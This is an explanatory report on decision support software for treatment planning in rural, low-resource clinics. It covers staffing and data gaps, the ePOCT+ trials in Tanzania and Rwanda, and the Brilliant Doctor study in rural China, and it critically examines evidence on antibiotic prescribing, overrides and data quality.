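# AI-supported treatment planning in rural and low-resource clinics: safety, clinician oversight and data quality

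## Who treats patients in rural clinics, and what a treatment-planning tool does

AI-supported treatment planning uses software to help a health worker decide what to do for a patient. A treatment plan is the set of decisions made in a consultation: which tests to run, what the diagnosis is, which drugs to give and at what dose, what to tell the patient, when to see the patient again and whether to refer. (Cancer specialists also use the phrase for calculating radiation doses, which is a different subject.) A decision support system is software that takes in a patient's data and advises on any of these decisions, but the health worker still makes them.

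In rural clinics in poorer countries, the health worker who treats patients is usually not a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to figures cited in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a trial in Kenya. Software might give a nurse some of a doctor's knowledge, but it might also give her bad advice when she has nobody to check it with.

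### The staff and the visit

Sheffel, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Human resource challenges in health systems*, pooled surveys of 8,916 health facilities in ten African countries, carried out from 2013 to 2019. They counted doctors, nurses, midwives and clinical officers (who in Kenya have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe) as clinicians. The average health centre or health post had 2.8 clinicians, and half had one or none. On unannounced visits, surveyors found about a third of health workers absent, mostly for authorised reasons such as training, outreach or sick leave. With absences taken into account, 64% of health centres and health posts had at most one clinician present.

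People with less training provide much of the remaining care. In health posts, the smallest facilities, doctors and clinical officers made up 7.5% of staff, and nurses and midwives made up a third. The remaining 59% were "other" workers, a share that reached 97% in Nigeria. This group presumably includes Nigeria's community health extension workers (CHEWs), who hold a three-year diploma and are often the main providers in rural public clinics. Community health workers (CHWs), local people with short training, give basic care outside the clinic and refer patients to it.

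Patient numbers vary more than accounts of overload suggest. Health workers in the surveys saw an average of 12.5 outpatients a day, and 12.8 in rural facilities, but national averages ranged from under three in Nigeria to 23 in Kenya and Mozambique. In 43% of facilities, workers saw fewer than five a day on average. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) describes a rural nurse who might treat more than 70 patients a day. Such clinics may well exist, but 70 is three times the average in the busiest countries surveyed.

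Visits are still short. *Content of Care in 15,000 Sick Child Consultations in Nine Lower-Income Countries* (2018) reports a median length of eight minutes, with health workers completing an average of eight of 24 recommended questions, examination steps and pieces of advice. A dozen visits of that length take less than two hours, so patient load cannot fully explain why they are short. Load clearly matters where it is heavy. In *Professional nurses' perspectives on the influence of Ideal Clinic status*, nurses in eThekwini, a South African metropolitan area, described listening to the main complaint and dispensing drugs without an examination to clear the queue.

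Lack of knowledge is the larger problem. In Sheffel and colleagues' surveys, health workers given standard written cases got both the diagnosis and the treatment right 56% of the time. Doctors and clinical officers scored 64%, nurses and midwives 52%, and other workers 40%. Rural workers scored 53% and urban workers 59%. After adjustment for training, type of facility, country and a few other factors, however, rural workers scored 1.5 points higher, so the gap seems to come from who works where. Scores differed far more between countries than between rural and urban areas. Rural workers scored 75% in Kenya and 30% in Nigeria.

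Health workers do not always apply the knowledge that written cases test. Maïga, Mady and colleagues (2025), in *Health service readiness and quality for sick child care*, combined household and clinic surveys from eight countries. Where surveyors watched consultations, health workers carried out between 51% and 60% of the procedures that the standards call for. The share of sick children who got appropriate treatment ranged from 7% in Nepal to 29% in Malawi. The researchers estimated these shares by multiplying survey averages, because nobody followed individual children, and they included children whose families never took them to a clinic.

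In *Health workforce*, the World Health Organization (WHO) projects a shortfall of 11.1 million health workers by 2030 and notes that rural areas are hard to staff. Software does not fill those posts, but it could plausibly narrow the gap in knowledge. That gap is widest among the workers with the least training to judge whether the software's advice is good.

### Tests, drugs, records and distance

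Nearly all clinics have malaria tests, but most other tests are less widely available. *Facility readiness and determinants of malaria test-before-treat implementation in public health facilities* reports that all 418 public facilities surveyed in two northern Nigerian states had rapid malaria tests, but only 20% to 24% of the rural ones had a microscopy service. *Cross sectional survey of maternal and newborn quality of care in Niger* found that 96% of facilities could test for malaria, while 13% of health centres could measure haemoglobin to test for anaemia. *Evaluating the gap in rapid diagnostic testing*, a study of Kenyan data, links this imbalance to donors, who mainly fund programmes for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. When a feverish child tests negative for malaria, the nurse therefore has little besides symptoms on which to base a diagnosis.

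Drugs and laboratory tests are also in short supply. *Capacity and performance of primary health care in Ethiopia* reports that average availability in 2022 was 39% for six essential medicines and 48% for twelve basic laboratory tests. Regional availability of the tests ranged from 26% in Gambella, in the far west, to 69% in the capital.

Many clinics keep their records on paper, or in several digital tools that do not connect. Brey, Gitau and colleagues note that staff must fill in registers and reporting forms that rarely help with the next consultation. An electronic medical record (EMR), the clinic's software for notes, test orders and prescriptions, needs at least a computer. In the Ghanaian district that *Improving experiences of neglected tropical diseases of the skin* describes, 15 of 16 facilities had electricity, but only four had a computer.

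None of the six smallest facilities in that district had a physician, so a patient who needs one has to travel, which is harder in some places than in others. *Baseline assessment of front-line health system capacity in vector-borne disease surveillance* covers eight clinics in Papua New Guinea. All eight were on a road, but patients often reached four of them on foot and one by boat. One clinic had a radio and two had phones on a closed network. A hospital referral is therefore hard for a family there to act on, and the nurse cannot count on being able to phone a doctor instead.

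### One feverish child, three kinds of software

In an invented case, a two-year-old girl has had a fever and a cough for three days. The nurse measures a temperature of 38.6 °C and counts 46 breaths a minute. The malaria test is negative. The clinic has no pulse oximeter, the finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood.

In a rule-based system, experts wrote every step by hand from guidelines. On a series of tablet screens, the nurse enters the child's age, weight, danger signs such as convulsions, breathing rate and test result. Each answer determines which screen comes next. WHO's guidelines for childhood illness count 40 breaths a minute or more as fast at this age, so a cough with 46 breaths a minute leads to a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the negative test rules out the malaria branch. The final screen shows the diagnosis, an antibiotic with the dose for her weight, and a date for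 the next visit. ePOCT+, a tablet tool for health centres in Rwanda and Tanzania, is a rule-based system. The same answers always produce the same advice, and anyone can trace how. However, the nurse has to enter a lot of data, and a child whose illness the experts left out gets no useful answer. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited effect of such tools in poorer countries to rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with daily work.

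A statistical prediction model is built from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. A computer finds the weights that best predict those outcomes from what clinicians recorded. Suppose the outcome is admission to hospital within a week. The score starts at −4 and gains 0.05 for each breath above 40 a minute, 0.8 for three days of fever and 1.2 for low blood oxygen. (These weights are made up.) The girl scores −4 + 0.3 (six breaths above 40) + 0.8 (three days of fever) = −2.9. A standard formula, risk = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts that to about 5%, and the nurse sees this number or a coloured band.

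But nobody measured the girl's oxygen. If the software treats the blank as normal, her predicted risk stays at 5%. If her oxygen is in fact low, the score is −1.7 and the risk is about 15%. To turn the percentage into a plan, somebody must have decided beforehand what level of risk justifies the trip to hospital. The percentage is also only useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that of every hundred children with a predicted risk of 5%, about five end up in hospital.

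A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and generates text in reply to text. The nurse types her usual clipped note into the EMR, with no special form to fill in, and includes her plan to give paracetamol and, despite a negative malaria test, a malaria drug. The software sends the note to the model with standing instructions from the developers, such as to follow national guidelines and grade how serious any problem is. The model then builds its reply a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The nurse might see a red warning about the negative test and breathing that is fast for the patient's age, with a suggestion to consider pneumonia and an antibiotic. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, displays green, yellow or red in this way.

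An LLM can process free text and address illnesses for which nobody wrote a rule. But it leaves no written path from note to advice for a supervisor to inspect, and its reply can contain a hallucination, which is content that neither the patient's record nor medical fact supports, such as a chest X-ray that nobody took. Agweyu and colleagues add that most training text comes from high-income health systems, so the model may be poorly suited to local diseases, note-taking and supplies, a problem known as dataset mismatch. Brey, Gitau and colleagues favour a hybrid in which an LLM handles the language and guideline rules supply the clinical logic. Two of them work for the Gates Foundation, which funded the Kenyan trial.

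### Where harm can enter

The girl's visit can go wrong at six points, whichever kind of software the clinic has.

1. Data are missing. The nurse skips the breathing count, or has no oximeter, and the software works from half a picture. Given how few of the recommended steps a usual visit includes, this is the ordinary case.
2. The advice is wrong, because of an outdated rule, a badly fitted weight or a hallucination.
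3. The advice is right but the clinic cannot carry it out. The antibiotic is out of stock, or the family cannot pay for the journey to hospital.
4. The health worker ignores good advice. A decision not to follow the system is an override, and many overrides are sensible; this one is not.
5. The health worker follows bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.
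6. No advice comes when the child needed it. The battery is flat, the network is down, or the screen shows green for a girl who should be on her way to hospital. A false green is hard to find afterwards, since it leaves no warning for anyone to review.

Testing the software on written cases can reveal wrong advice and missed warnings. The other points depend on the clinic and the person using the tablet, so researchers can learn little about them from written cases and need studies with real patients.

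### Terms that the studies use

Most such studies compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who do not. A small example from the Kenyan trial fits the girl's case. Among patients who received a malaria drug, 6 of 30 in the group with the software had no positive test, against 7 of 29 in the group without it. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not, so the odds here are 6/24, or 0.25, with the software and 7/22, or 0.32, without it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.79. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means the event was less common with the software. Agweyu and colleagues report 0.76 because their model also allows for differences between clinicians and between clinics. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks when events are rare, but it is further from 1 when they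 are common. For example, a rise in risk from 50% to 75% is a risk ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 3.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the malaria drugs, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.17 to 3.43. The software may have cut the odds of a wrong prescription by four fifths or more than tripled them, and 59 patients are too few to tell. An interval that includes 1 is consistent with no effect but doesn't prove there was none.

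Cluster randomisation means randomly assigning whole groups, such as clinicians, clinics or villages, instead of single patients. The Kenyan team randomised clinical officers because a clinician who learns something from the software will still know it when treating patients without it. Randomising by group reduces statistical power, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and each one adds less new information. The team planned for a "design effect" of 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

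In a blinded review, experts rate care without knowing which clinicians had the software, so their opinion of AI cannot bias their ratings. But if they work from the clinicians' notes, and the software mainly improves those notes, they may rate the care as better than it was.

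## A rule-based tablet tool in Rwandan and Tanzanian health centres

ePOCT+ (short for "electronic point-of-care tests plus") is a tablet tool that guides a health worker through a visit with a sick child, from the first complaint to the prescription. A Swiss, Tanzanian and Rwandan team built it mainly to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, since overuse helps bacteria become resistant. Two large trials have compared it with usual care in a total of 72 public health facilities, many of them rural, where nurses and clinical officers see most patients.

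### From guideline to decision tree

Clinicians on the team wrote the rules by hand rather than having a model learn them from data. They started from WHO's chart booklet on childhood illness and an earlier tool of their own, and used national guidelines for conditions that the booklet leaves out, as Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues explain in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite* (2023). Software needs yes-or-no branches, so the team had to settle many points that the written guidelines leave open. They also had to choose signs that a nurse can assess. They left out capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin), although it predicts severe illness well, because Tanzanian health workers doubted that measuring it was feasible in primary care.

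In each country, a panel that usually included health ministry representatives reviewed the rules. For the more novel branches in Tanzania and Rwanda, each member gave an opinion, and the panel discussed the opinions and decided the final version by majority vote. Clinicians draw the branches themselves in a drag-and-drop program, so no programmer has to interpret what they meant.

The early branches identify children who need a hospital. They are deliberately sensitive, so some referrals will be unnecessary. The later branches decide on antibiotics and have to be more specific, because few of the remaining children need the drugs. In a made-up example, 5 in 100 children with a cough need an antibiotic, and a certain sign is five times as common in those children as in the rest. The sign raises the odds from 5/95 to 25/95, so a child with it still has only a 21% chance of needing the drug.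 If a blood test result is also five times as common in those children, and independent of the sign, the two together raise the odds to 125/95, a 57% chance. In ePOCT+ the blood test measures C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation.

### A child with a cough

The invented two-year-old from the earlier example has had a fever and cough for three days, takes 46 breaths a minute and has tested negative for malaria. This time, her clinic has ePOCT+ and its accompanying equipment. A simplified account of the visit follows.

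1. A clerk registers the girl on the tablet. In some clinics, reception staff also weigh her and measure her upper arm, which helps detect malnutrition.
2. The nurse enters the complaints and answers questions about danger signs, such as convulsions, vomiting everything and being unable to drink.
3. She takes the girl's temperature, counts her breaths and, because the complaint is a cough, clips an oximeter to her finger. It reads 96%. The nurse could also tick "severe difficult breathing needing referral", which the screen marks as an answer that leads to hospital. She doesn't.
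4. Her answers bring up a list of tests. The laboratory technician does a malaria test and a CRP test, and would add a haemoglobin test if the answers pointed to anaemia.
5. The screen shows a proposed diagnosis. A suspected pneumonia ends up as simple, bacterial or viral, and only the bacterial kind calls for an antibiotic, as Alexandra Kulinkina, an epidemiologist on the team, explains in KIOS's *Can a digital tablet cut back a country's overuse of antibiotics?*. The girl's CRP is low, so the diagnosis is viral pneumonia.
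6. The nurse accepts or rejects the diagnosis and the treatment, and can add her own. On the last page she records whether she prescribed an antibiotic and whether she referred the girl.

Under WHO's breathing-rate rule alone, this girl would have received an antibiotic. The CRP result changed the plan, and a clinic that ran out of CRP tests would lose that benefit even if the tablet worked perfectly.

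### The randomised trial in Tanzania

For *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (2023), Tan, Kavishe and colleagues randomly selected 40 of 68 eligible public dispensaries and health centres, then randomised 20 to ePOCT+ and 20 to usual care. Three of the five districts were rural. Clinicians in the usual-care facilities recorded their visits in the same tablet app but got no advice from it. Over 11 months, staff enrolled 44,306 visits by children under 15.

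Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first visits with ePOCT+ and 70.1% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 46 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 58).

Prescribing fewer antibiotics could leave more children ill, so the researchers also checked whether children recovered. About a week after the visit, they asked parents whether the child was better. "Clinical failure" meant that the child was neither cured nor improved, or had gone into hospital unexpectedly. The researchers had decided in advance that ePOCT+ would count as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a rise of 30% or more in the risk of failure. Failure rates were 3.7% with ePOCT+ and 3.8% without, a risk ratio of 0.97 (0.85 to 1.10), which was well within that limit. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and 11 in the other, too few to compare.

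Those antibiotic rates come from what clinicians entered in the app. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024) placed observers in 18 of the 40 facilities for 450 visits. The observers saw antibiotics prescribed in 37% of visits with ePOCT+ and 76% without it. Over the same days, the clinicians recorded 31% and 68%. Prescribing seems to have halved, which is still a large effect but smaller than the main result.

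### The study in Rwanda

*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 health centres in two western districts, where nurses treat the children. In one district, 92% of people live in rural areas. The team did not randomise the centres. It wanted to introduce the tool in stages, as a government would, and divided the centres into two groups of 16 with similar patient numbers, electricity and computer use. Group A used ePOCT+ for ten months, while Group B gave usual care for five months and then switched to ePOCT+. Staff enrolled 59,921 visits, and the analysis included the 47,822 that were for a new illness.

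| Outcome | Group B, usual care | Group A, ePOCT+, first five months | Group B, ePOCT+, after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, among visits that nurses completed in the app | 70.5% | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| Antibiotic, if every incomplete visit counts as one | 80.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| Clinical failure, among completed visits | 12.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Hospital admission within a week, all children followed up | 1.05% | 1.94% | 1.47% |

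The widely quoted fall from 71% to 25% is therefore a difference between two groups of health centres over the same five months. KIOS describes it as a change in the same 32 clinics, but the clinics that switched went from 70.5% to 27.5%.

Both of those falls exclude the roughly 30% of visits that nurses did not complete in the app. Nobody knows what the nurses prescribed in these visits. Counting them all as ending in an antibiotic prescription raises the rate in every column. It may be more realistic to assume that nurses prescribed antibiotics in them at the usual rate of 70.5%, which would make the overall rate after the switch about 36% in Group A and 43% in Group B. Kulinkina and colleagues also think the real effect is closer to the estimate from the analysis that includes every visit.

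The evidence on children's health is less clear in Rwanda than in Tanzania. Among completed visits, the adjusted risk ratio for clinical failure was 1.07 (0.97 to 1.18) between the groups and 1.00 (0.92 to 1.10) after the switch compared with before. The team used the same 30% margin, which is generous. Under usual care, 12.8% of children fail to recover, and the margin would allow a rate of up to 16.6%. When incomplete visits were included, failure was slightly but detectably more common in the ePOCT+ periods, by 14% between groups and 9% after the switch.

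Hospital admissions were about twice as common in Group A as in Group B under usual care. Kulinkina and colleagues suggest that Group A's patients were sicker to begin with, because they found no significant increase among completed visits when Group B switched. They may be right, but admissions in Group B did rise after the switch among all children followed up, with a risk ratio of 1.32 (1.01 to 1.73). Some of the extra admissions could be a benefit, since nurses diagnosed a severe illness in 12% to 13% of visits with ePOCT+, compared with under 1% without it. Better detection doesn't explain the extra admissions that no nurse had advised, although most of those children were cured or improved within the week. The randomised Tanzanian trial recorded 57 such admissions with ePOCT+ and 50 without. This is fairly reassuring, but the interval for the risk ratio, 0.77 to 1.69, doesn't rule out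 a real increase.

Detecting a severe illness also helps only if the family reaches a hospital. In Rwanda, fewer than 15% of the children whom nurses referred for admission had gone into hospital within a week. In Tanzania, between 17% and 20% had.

Neither trial included the most remote clinics. The Tanzanian team required facilities to have at least 20 visits a week by young children and to be within 150 km of a research institute. The Rwandan team excluded all health posts and four health centres that were difficult to reach. The Tanzanian facilities received tablets, a router, a local server and, where needed, batteries or solar power. Staff in the Tanzanian ePOCT+ group still reported computer problems on 7% of days and power cuts on 6%.

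### How much of the effect came from the software?

Clinics using ePOCT+ received CRP and haemoglobin tests, oximeters and extra training along with the app. In Tanzania, mentors visited every two or three months and sent messages or phoned three to four times a month. Dashboards let clinics in both countries compare their antibiotic rates with those of other clinics. The trials tested this package as a whole, so they cannot show how much each part contributed.

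Kulinkina and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in Kenya and Senegal of a similar tool with oximetry but no CRP or haemoglobin tests. Antibiotic prescribing fell by only 15% to 23% in that study. Decision support systems in the routine health programmes of Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa reduced antibiotic prescribing little or not at all.

The best comparison comes from a trial of the tool's predecessor, e-POCT. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests for the management* reports on this trial, which randomised individual children at nine clinics in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, to e-POCT or an electronic version of WHO's guidelines. Both groups had software, so the software alone cannot account for a difference between them. Tan and colleagues attribute the lower antibiotic use with e-POCT to the CRP test and other changes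 to the rules. A health ministry that bought only the tablets should probably expect a much smaller effect than the trials found.

### Skipped visits, overrides and guessed answers

Clinicians in Tanzania used ePOCT+ in 76% of visits. In Rwanda the figure was 75% in Group A and 64% in Group B after it switched. Group B had fewer staff and more patients, and Kulinkina and colleagues mention high staff turnover in the more remote district. Nurses also had to enter much of the same information in paper registers, insurance forms and, in some centres, an electronic medical record. Clinicians used the tool in 95% of the Tanzanian visits that observers attended, so observed visits may be a poor guide to routine use.

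Nurses who did use the tool in Rwanda often overrode it. They rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses it proposed. They rarely rejected a proposed antibiotic, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were their own additions. Victor Rwandarwacu, a doctor who helped lead the study, told KIOS that nurses worry about a child coming back the same night. Kulinkina and colleagues infer from how frequent the additions were that they reflected habit rather than a response to unusual cases, but some may still have been sensible. Kulinkina says antibiotics should ideally be prescribed at around 10% to 15% of visits.

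Nurses can also bypass the tool while appearing to use it. The app requires them to answer certain questions before continuing, but it cannot verify that they examined the child. In the Tanzanian visits that Tan and colleagues observed, clinicians with ePOCT+ checked on average 46% of 14 major symptoms and signs, compared with 26% in the usual-care group. They counted breaths in 29% of the children who needed it and measured oxygen in 15%. They asked about convulsions in a third of visits, and the rest of the required answers were guesses or, at best, impressions.

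Tan and colleagues judged antibiotic decisions appropriate in 82% of visits with ePOCT+ and 51% without, but they compared each prescription with the clinician's own diagnosis. If a clinician guessed the breathing rate and reached the wrong diagnosis, a prescription that matched it still counted as appropriate, which weakens one of the study's better results.

Measurements that staff do take may be wrong. Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers using a digital clinical decision*, searched the records of 20,085 Rwandan visits for suspicious patterns, such as repeated values. They then observed 188 visits in the ten health centres with the most irregular data. Staff weighed 70% of children incorrectly and took the temperature incorrectly in 67%. Workers with little training took most of these measurements in the reception area. Nurses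 skipped the breathing count in 43% of cases, partly because they thought it unimportant when the clinic was busy. The average clinic presumably does better, since the researchers chose the centres with the worst records.

### Why fixed rules are easier to check

A panel of paediatricians can read a decision tree and debate a single branch, and testers can enter a set of answers knowing in advance what the result should be. Before the trials, Tan and colleagues ran automated tests on each diagnosis and checked every drug dose by hand against the child's weight and age. The team also worked through more than 500 cases at their desks. After a rule changes, the software can rerun old tests to confirm that nothing else has changed. If the tool gives bad advice about a child, the team can correct the branch that produced it.

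None of this transfers easily to an LLM. Developers cannot list every note a nurse might type, and a small change in wording can change the reply. They can test a sample of cases, but they have no single branch to correct after an error, and they need to test again with each new version of the model.

Such checks only establish that the tablet does what the experts intended, and the experts may be wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines are not always based on good evidence, or on evidence from clinics like these. Most of the signs and models they reviewed were not accurate enough for primary care.

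### What the rules cost

Early use in clinics showed how rigid the rules were. When a child with convulsions arrived in the middle of another consultation, the clinician put the tablet aside and gave the wrong type of antibiotic at the wrong dose. The developers responded by adding an emergency button that opens treatment guidance at any point. They also added alternative drugs for when the recommended one is out of stock. Clinicians who had not counted a child's breaths could not continue, and the team feared they would invent a number, so it let them estimate the rate, with a warning.

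Limited coverage is a constant problem. Users of older tools complained that they could not reach the diagnosis they had in mind, so ePOCT+ includes injuries, urinary infections and abdominal pain. Injuries alone account for 4% to 22% of visits in the Tanzanian data the team consulted. But the tool is only for children with acute illnesses, so it cannot help a nurse treat an adult with high blood pressure.

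KIOS reports that a visit with ePOCT+ takes about ten minutes and that nurses in a rural Rwandan clinic can see 60 patients a day. Sixty such visits would take one nurse ten hours. The usual load in the study looks more manageable, since its health centres saw a median of roughly 240 to 290 children under five a month and had eight or nine outpatient clinicians on average. The duplicate paperwork may be a bigger obstacle than the length of the visits. Rwanda's health ministry is developing a national EMR, and the researchers are discussing with officials how to build some version of ePOCT+ into it.

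Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date as guidelines, local diseases and drug supplies change. The team drafted separate versions for Tanzania, Rwanda, Senegal, Kenya and India, and every major revision went back to the review panels. This process is slow and needs money after a research project ends, but it means that no rule changes without a clinician's approval.

### Could the tool learn from its own records?

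In the last stage of WHO's scheme for turning guidelines into software, developers train the rules on local data. ePOCT+ had not reached that stage in either trial. Tan and colleagues plan to use the trial data to find out which signs predict illness. They have already done this on a small scale with data from two earlier tools, in which an oxygen level below 90% and a thin upper arm, among other signs, predicted clinical failure. They took these findings into account when writing the new rules, but still relied on expert judgement.

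*Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* tests a machine-learning method on ePOCT+ data from 92 facilities and describes why it is difficult to train a model directly on the records. Under the tool's rules, diarrhoea that has lasted less than 14 days is always "acute diarrhoea". A model trained on those records could predict the diagnosis perfectly but would have learned only what the experts had already written. The data also have gaps, because a nurse sees many questions only if earlier answers lead to them.

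To improve on the experts, a model would need information that their rules did not determine, such as whether the child had recovered a week later. The researchers recorded recovery in both trials, but they lost track of about 15% of the children in Tanzania and 30% in Rwanda. In Rwanda they also discarded the results of home visits by community health workers, who had reported implausibly few children still ill.

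## A decision support system in rural Chinese clinics

In the ePOCT+ trials, clinics received tests, mentors and training along with the software. Clinicians in Pinggu, a rural part of Beijing municipality, received hardly any training when they got a decision support system called Brilliant Doctor in early 2019. *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines how they were using it about six months later. The system was mainly meant to suggest diagnoses during the visit, but clinicians seldom used it for that.

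### Six clinics in Pinggu

The researchers had no ties to the developer. They approached all 18 of Pinggu's first-tier clinics, the lowest level of the Chinese health system, and six agreed to take part. They interviewed 22 clinicians and observed for four to six hours a day over ten days. Clinic heads helped recruit the interviewees, which may have made some careful about what they said. The study did not measure whether diagnoses or patients' health improved.

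Most interviewees were physicians or surgeons, four specialised in traditional Chinese medicine, and nearly all had practised for at least eight years. Many rural patients see someone with less training. *Effect of a comprehensive package based on combined C-reactive protein* (2026) covers a part of Hubei province where each village clinic has one nurse and one village doctor with three to five years of vocational training.

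Brilliant Doctor opened in a window beside the EMR. It listed three possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, and suggested tests, drugs and treatments further down. On a sample screen, the first diagnosis is a heart attack, at 54%, and the second is gastritis, at 3%. Clinicians could type their notes in the EMR as usual, and the list would update. They could also click through about 50 questions on symptoms, medical history, diet and mood, and the software would write much of the note.

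### Ten minutes of questions in a four-minute visit

Clicking through the questions took at least ten minutes, but most visits lasted two to four minutes. One clinician said that a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day, which would take twelve and a half hours at ten minutes each. Several patients often crowded into the room at once and interrupted, and the clinics had too few nurses to take histories or blood pressure beforehand.

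The developers assumed that a doctor questions the patient, writes up the symptoms, makes a diagnosis and then chooses a treatment, one step at a time. In Pinggu, doctors typed while the patient talked and had already decided on a diagnosis by the time they finished entering the symptoms. Interviewees also estimated that 80% of patients came only for a repeat prescription or the referral hospitals required before seeing them. Doctors handled these visits with ready-made EMR templates, but Brilliant Doctor still prompted them for a full history.

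Some clinicians also resented having to follow the software's line of reasoning. One complained that he had to mark questions he would never ask, such as marital status, as "not applicable" to reach the next page. He tried the questions a couple of times and gave up. The software's window took up a third of the screen and could cover the "Save" button, so clinicians minimised it.

### What a two-line note leaves out

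Typing was therefore the only practical way to use the system, but short notes gave it little information. In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to a clinic like these with pain in his upper abdomen. The doctor types "upper abdominal pain since yesterday, nausea" on the first line of the note and "omeprazole, seven days" on the second. Omeprazole reduces stomach acid.

A heart attack can feel like indigestion. Suppose that of 1,000 men of this age with the same first line in their notes, 20 are having one. From that line alone, the software's best estimate of the chance of a heart attack is 2%, and gastritis looks much more likely. But the man has also been sweating, and the pain comes on when he walks uphill. If sweating is three times as common in the men having a heart attack as in the others, pain on effort is four times as common, and the two are independent, the odds rise from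 20/980 to 240/980, a chance of about 20%. That is a good reason to record the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram, which at least one of the Pinggu clinics could do.

The doctor may never have asked about sweating, or may have heard the answer and left it out. The note is the same in both cases, so the software can't distinguish them. The timing makes this worse, because by the time the first line is complete, the doctor has already settled on gastritis and is typing the name of the drug. A warning would have to change his mind while the next patient is waiting.

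Brilliant Doctor also lacked some data for reasons unrelated to typing speed. Laboratory results did not pass into it automatically, and health regulations barred first-tier clinicians from diagnosing some conditions. If they suspected hypertension, they could only record high blood pressure and refer the patient to a hospital, so an important diagnosis might never reach the software.

Wang and colleagues argue that a more accurate algorithm would not have changed their findings. This is convincing where a fact or a scanner was missing, but less so where clinicians complained that the system's first suggestion was wrong. The researchers propose using speech recognition to fill in the EMR from the conversation. This would record the man's sweating if he mentioned it, but someone would still need to ask him about the hill.

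### Advice that the clinics could not follow

One doctor described an older patient with a history of bronchitis who was short of breath after flu and might have pneumonia or emphysema. Brilliant Doctor could suggest the right tests, including a CT scan, but none of the six clinics had a scanner, and the doctor already knew he would have to refer the patient. He had largely stopped looking at the suggested tests because he knew which ones his clinic could do. A clinician with that habit will also miss the occasional suggestion that is useful and feasible.

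The system had no link to the clinic's pharmacy, so it recommended drugs that were out of stock or that a first-tier clinic was not allowed to keep. Clinicians relied on handwritten lists of available drugs, which they updated weekly. The software also did not account for a patient's income or insurance, although doctors routinely discussed cost before prescribing.

The system was of little use to some clinicians because its developers had designed it mainly for internal medicine. Surgeons found that it did not properly cover wounds and fractures. It also lacked the diagnosis codes and medicines used in traditional Chinese medicine.

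### Warnings without reasons

Some alerts were warnings to use a drug with caution and others were prohibitions, but clinicians complained that the system did not adequately explain either kind. When there were many alerts, clinicians did not read them all. For diagnoses, the window highlighted the symptoms behind a suggestion but did not show how much each one contributed. Clinicians felt they had to check the advice themselves because they would be held responsible for the result, but they did not have enough time to do so.

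Low confidence scores also discouraged the clinicians. A score of 30% looked like a weak answer, but it may be accurate when several illnesses fit a short note.

Clinicians sometimes trusted the system too readily. One followed its dose of one pill a day for tamsulosin, a prostate drug. Some of his older patients started taking two without asking him and reported that it worked well. He checked the package only after hearing this, and found that it allowed one or two.

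### What clinicians used it for instead

Clinicians found uses for Brilliant Doctor, mostly ones that needed little typing. Its search function, a secondary feature, became a popular way to look up doses and side effects because the clinic computers had no internet connection. Searching replaced spreadsheets, notes on the wall and calls to the pharmacy. One doctor taught himself between patients by reading the similar cases from top hospitals that the system displayed. Clinicians also valued alerts about drugs that should not be combined.

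Many of the doctors made their own diagnosis first and then checked whether the system agreed. This can catch a mistake when the two differ, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software reads a note that the doctor wrote with a diagnosis already in mind. In the invented case, it would put gastritis first and the doctor would feel more confident, though he would have learned nothing new about the patient. One interviewee said that agreement made him more confident in this way.

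Wang and colleagues report that most participants thought the system was already helping with their work, but that clinicians rarely used it in practice. Both findings could be true if participants were praising the search function and an occasional second opinion, but only records of what they clicked on could show whether this was the case.

### Company figures and official targets

The Chinese technology company Baidu acquired Brilliant Doctor shortly after the fieldwork. The government has since made such tools a national priority. A five-year plan described in *Nation aims for AI-fueled healthcare* (2025) includes using AI to strengthen local clinics. Mu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, cite a target of full integration into primary care by 2030.

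The largest figures come from iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. Its medical assistant has made over 1.1 billion diagnostic suggestions in more than 77,000 primary care institutions and helped write over 450 million records, according to Zhang Yifan's 2026 report in the *Securities Times*. These figures measure the software's output, but not how many suggestions doctors read, how many were right or whether any patients benefited.

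In a company announcement, iFLYTEK (2025) also claims that its medical model diagnoses and treats as well as an attending physician in a top hospital. Even if that is true, such a physician is used to having a CT scanner nearby, and Pinggu's clinicians received a lot of advice that was suited to a better-equipped hospital.

A village clinic may at least have more time for each patient. iFLYTEK (2023) profiles a village doctor in Haiyuan County, in north-west China, who sees just over 20 patients a day and uses the assistant routinely. The profile is promotional, but a doctor with 20 patients a day could fit in a few extra questions.

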